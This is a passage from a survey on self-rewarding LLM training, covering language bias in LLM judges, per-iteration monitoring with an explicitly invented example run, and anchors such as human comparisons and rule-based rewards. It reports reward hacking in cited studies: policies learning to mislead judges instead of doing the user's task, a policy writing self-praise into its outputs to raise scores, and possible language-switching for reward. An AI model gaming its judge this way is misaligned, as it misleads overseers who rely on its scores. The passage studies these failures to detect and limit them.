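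A judge's bias toward long answers can also vary by language. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer 7.5 to 8.9 percentage points more often than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly less often than people did in Hindi and Yoruba. A self-rewarding loop might therefore lengthen answers faster in some languages than in others, and a single length penalty might be too weak for some languages and too strong for others.

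### Cut-off scores across languages

The shift also matters when developers use one cut-off score for several languages. Suppose they keep only answers marked 4 or higher, and the judge gives Hindi answers half a point more than English ones of the same quality. A Hindi answer that deserves 3.5 then passes, while an English answer that deserves 3.9 does not. The training data will contain too many Hindi answers, some of them below the intended standard. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuning on answers marked 5 would have this problem if repeated in several languages.

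A filter on the *difference* between two marks has the opposite effect. If developers keep only pairs whose marks differ by at least one point, the shift cancels out, but languages with a narrow range of marks lose more of their pairs.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues subtracted each language's average shift from that language's scores. With the cut-off at the median score, this reduced the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured languages from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores differs between languages, and because changing the language affects some answers' scores more than others.

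This correction would be riskier in a self-rewarding loop. Zhou, Resck and colleagues could treat a difference in average scores as bias because the content was the same in every language. A model's own Hindi and English answers differ in quality, so subtracting the averages would remove real differences along with the bias. Developers would need to estimate the bias from translations of the same answers, then use that estimate to correct the scores of the model's own answers.

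Correcting by language also requires knowing which language an answer is in. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put an English frame around Hindi content, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%. They also warn that a model trained on raw scores could learn to switch languages to get more reward.

### Answers in different languages to one prompt

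A bias towards English matters when the candidates for one prompt are in different languages. Developers may add translated answers deliberately, or the model may answer in the wrong language, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct often does with Russian prompts. If the model writes two answers to a Russian prompt in Russian and two in English, then compares them directly, a bias towards English may lead it to label an English answer "chosen". DPO then trains the model to answer Russian prompts in English more often. If the model scores each answer separately, the bias could instead favour the Russian answers.

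The original loop's marking scheme has no criterion for the language of the answer, unlike the GPT-4 scoring prompt that Yang and colleagues used to check their language-gap rule. Even with such a criterion, a judge may overlook a mixture of languages. In one part of *MM-EVAL*, judges and reward models had to prefer a clean answer to a copy with foreign words inserted. Their accuracy ranged from 53.7% to 97.6%, and GPT-4o reached 69.2%. Mixed text also makes verdicts less stable. In Yin's experiment, swapping the order of the answers changed 18.1% of verdicts on mixed text, compared with 12.1% in English. Using a detector to remove answers in the wrong language before judging would avoid most of these problems, though detectors also make mistakes on mixed text.

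### Evidence from training

The claim that self-rewarding loops favour some languages is inferred from studies of judges, and those studies did not train models on the judges' verdicts. Researchers have used self-scoring in multilingual training. For example, *CONGRAD* (2025), a method for multilingual preference alignment, includes the original loop's additive marking scheme in prompts for self-rewarding iterative DPO. A direct test would measure, for each language in the same run, label accuracy, the number of usable pairs and the improvement in answers.

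An experiment with separate reward models gives some idea of how much the choice of judge could matter. *mR3* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with DPO, using either of two multilingual reward models to score the answers. Before training, the model's win rate on a test of difficult prompts was 49.1% in English and 39.1% on the multilingual version. Training with the paper's own reward model raised the rates to 57.3% and 45.2%, widening English's lead from 10.0 to 12.1 points. Training with the other reward model raised them to 56.2% and 47.0%, narrowing the lead to 9.2 points. The English win rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so neither change is clear evidence that a judge favoured one language.

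## Checking a run and anchoring it to outside evidence

Self-reward can rise because the answers are getting better or because the judge is getting worse, so developers need other measurements after every iteration, including at least one from outside the model. The best time to take them is after the new model has written and scored its next batch of answers but before anyone trains on that batch, because any bad labels in it haven't done harm yet.

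### Measurements after each iteration

The most important measurement is label accuracy, the share of the model's preference labels that match new human judgements. Developers draw a random sample of the preference pairs they are about to train on, hide the labels and ask people which answer is better. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about four points. Checking only the highest-scoring pairs would bias the estimate, though it might find the most damaging errors sooner.

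The pairs have to be new because the policy's answers change. A fixed set of older pairs is still useful for comparison. If accuracy falls only on the new pairs, the judge may be as good as before but have a harder task.

The other measurements are cheaper:

| Measurement | Failure it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy on human comparisons | Wrong labels | Biases that the human raters share with the judge |
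| Agreement with the previous judge | A sudden change in the judge's standards | Errors that both judges make |
| Average answer length | A growing preference for long answers | Padding or overconfidence at a constant length |
| Share of prompts lost to ties | Marks crowding near the maximum | Answers in the wrong order |
| Diversity of answers | The approach of collapse | Whether the most common answer is right |
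| Accuracy on checkable tasks | Loss of knowledge or reasoning | The quality of open-ended answers |

Developers can measure diversity by counting the different final answers in 16 attempts at a math problem, or by checking how similar the answers to an open-ended prompt are. Diversity can fall without a drop in accuracy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

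Developers should take all these measurements separately for each language, since an average across languages can hide a decline in one. This multiplies the cost of human comparisons, because each language needs its own sample. Some prompts should come from speakers of the language, as translated English prompts rarely test local content.

A language model can do some of the comparing if developers first check it against known answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained one model both to reason and to criticise its own steps, and used GPT-5-mini to grade the criticism. On a subset with known final answers, GPT-5-mini was correct about 90% of the time. This only partly supports using it to grade the criticism, because judging a single step is a different task from judging a final answer.

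### An invented run

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a model in English and Swahili. Training on M1's labels produced M2, and training on M2's labels produced M3. M3 has now labelled the batch for the third iteration. People compared 400 pairs per language each time.

| Measurement | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-reward (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
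| Label accuracy, English (%) | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Label accuracy, Swahili (%) | 66 | 62 | 54 |
| Agreement with the previous judge (%) | – | 85 | 93 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,400 | 1,550 | 2,100 |
| Prompts lost to ties (%) | 15 | 22 | 41 |
| Different results in 16 attempts | 5.1 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on checkable tasks (%) | 58 | 61 | 60 |

Before the run, the developer chose a stopping rule that forbids training on a language's labels if their accuracy has fallen below M1's by more than the margin of error. Comparing every model with M1 also catches small declines that add up over several rounds. If length, ties or diversity changes sharply, the developer collects more human comparisons before deciding.

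With these sample sizes, a fall has to exceed about six points in English or seven in Swahili for chance to be an unlikely explanation. M2's labels pass, with falls of one point in English and four in Swahili. M3's Swahili labels clearly fail, with a fall of twelve points that reduces the net signal per pair from 0.32 with M1's labels to 0.08. M3's five-point fall in English could still be chance. Tripling both English samples would reduce the margin to about three and a half points, which would probably be enough to show whether the English labels have got worse.

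Between M2 and M3, answers got 35% longer, ties nearly doubled and diversity fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the self-reward, the agreement between judges and the checkable tasks would have missed these changes and continued training. The 93% agreement is particularly misleading, because successive judges can make the same mistakes, as in CREAM.

The developer also has to decide which model to keep. M3's poor labels aren't direct evidence that its answers are poor, because it learned to answer from M2's better labels. People have to compare the two models' answers to the same prompts. Suppose M3 wins 52% of 400 comparisons in English and 43% in Swahili. The English result is compatible with no difference, but M3 is probably worse in Swahili. A developer who needs both languages would stop here and keep M2. One who needs only English could collect more labels and perhaps continue,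 though Swahili might get even worse because the languages share parameters.

### Why a language model is a weak final examiner

Replacing the human raters with a strong language model would save most of the cost, but that model may share the training judge's mistakes, and its ratings would then show an improvement that people wouldn't see.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges on these scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

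They then used the small judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the outcome of training with that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
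|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

Every policy eventually scored close to the maximum with the judge that trained it. With the non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. Agreement on the fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The third and fourth judges in the table had almost the same agreement but led to opposite outcomes, and the policies trained by the judge with the highest agreement ended with low scores from the reference judge. This is another reason to measure label accuracy on the current policy's answers.

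Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by one of the successful policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently got high scores by misleading the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to prevent this, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same policy scored 89.6% in creative writing and 39.1% on difficult prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to mislead judges. It scored 90.8% and 86.2% respectively, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so a judge from another company might have done better. The policies trained from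 the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

These judges were separate from the policies and did not change during training, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a self-rewarding loop, but it does show that two language models can give excellent marks to a policy whose answers a person would reject at a glance. Someone should therefore read a random sample of answers after each iteration, as well as comparing pairs. If a bad habit appears in a tenth of all answers, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one example.

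### What each anchor costs and covers

The measurements can show that the labels are getting worse, but improving them takes an anchor. The main options differ in cost and in the tasks they cover:

| Anchor | Cost | Tasks covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A few minutes of a rater's time per pair | Any, if raters know the subject and language | Too slow to label every pair |
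| Checkable answers | Writing the problems and tests, then very little | Mathematics, code, rules of format | No information on style or open-ended advice |
| One outside judge | An extra model call per answer | Any | Its own biases |
| Several outside judges | A call to each | Any | Errors that they share |
| Rules mixed with a judge | Writing the rules, plus the judge's calls | Any, but anchored only where a rule applies | The judge still decides most of the reward |

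Collecting human comparisons is practical for monitoring but slow for training. At three minutes each, 400 comparisons take 20 hours, while labelling all 6,942 pairs from the original loop's second round would take about 350 hours. Comparisons used for training can't also serve as the test, so developers need to keep the two sets apart.

An outside judge need not be very large. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same model with three judges, all using the same written criteria, and a judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion or Anthropic's commercial model Sonnet. However, the Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, so more of the trained model's answers reached the length limit. The final evaluation was also done by a language model.

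Outside judges can introduce biases that the self-rewarding model did not have. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal representations. The tendencies to agree with the user and to favour particular models' writing styles were harder to correct.

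Pooling several judges' votes, as RLER does, helps with errors the judges don't share. Another approach gives the judge information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy receives only a question, while a fixed judge also receives a list of weighted criteria and a passage from the document the question is based on. With the right passage, such a judge could reject an invented date for a town's first railway station, which a self-judge with no access to the facts cannot do.

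### Mixing rules with a judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, trains a model to predict what a computer system will return after an AI agent acts, such as the output of a terminal command. A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, for a total reward between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a rule-based program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The team combined the judged and rule-based rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1.

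During training, the policy learned to put praise for itself into its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully with every field correct. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team credits the rule-based reward with limiting this, because praise can't influence a program. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output is predictable, and gave it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. Because all three measures were used together, it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

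The mixing ratio limits how much a rule can correct the judge. If the team applied the 9-to-1 weights to each prediction, the rule adds 2.5 points to a correct one and nothing to a wrong one. The correct prediction would then rank higher only if the judge scored the wrong one less than about 2.8 points above it on the 25-point scale. For example, a wrong prediction that the judge marks 23 would still beat a correct one marked 19, by 20.7 to 19.6.

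*AudioRSI* (2026) gives the outside check more weight. The method trains a model to answer questions about sound, and the model also compares its own lines of reasoning:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the self-critique lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.5. The self-critique can then raise one right answer's reward above another's, but it can never raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's. This protection requires a known answer to every question, so it can't be used for open-ended requests.

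### Self-judging in developers' own training

Large developers have started to use self-judging for open-ended tasks, alongside rules and tests for tasks with checkable answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an early example, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model trained on mathematics and logic problems with known answers and on code with tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it compared its own answers in pairs, using general criteria and others that people had written for particular kinds of request.

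Moonshot anchored this judge by first training the model to judge on preference data, then continually updating the judge during reinforcement learning with results from the checkable tasks. Moonshot claims that better judgement in mathematics and code carries over to essays, but reports no separate test of this. It also set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised longer answers.

One of the judge's rules prohibits praising the user at the start of an answer, and another prohibits explaining why the answer is good, a habit also seen in Qwen-AgentWorld. Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria also discourage expressing doubt, so the model may overstate its certainty. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. The ranking is good outside evidence about the finished model, but it can't show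 how much the self-judging contributed.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using separate reward models that return a single number for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself judged the answers against written criteria. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the policy's answering and judging together, with a small and varied set of human annotations. It still used rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. DeepSeek trained specialist models this way, then trained a single final model to imitate more than ten of them.

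DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but the description of the method does not compare them with a separate judge's scores. This claim calls for caution because in the company's earlier work on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model tended to approve flawed proofs it had just written.

The term "self-judging" sometimes refers to a judge that is separate from the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, uses it for an 8-billion-parameter model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good.
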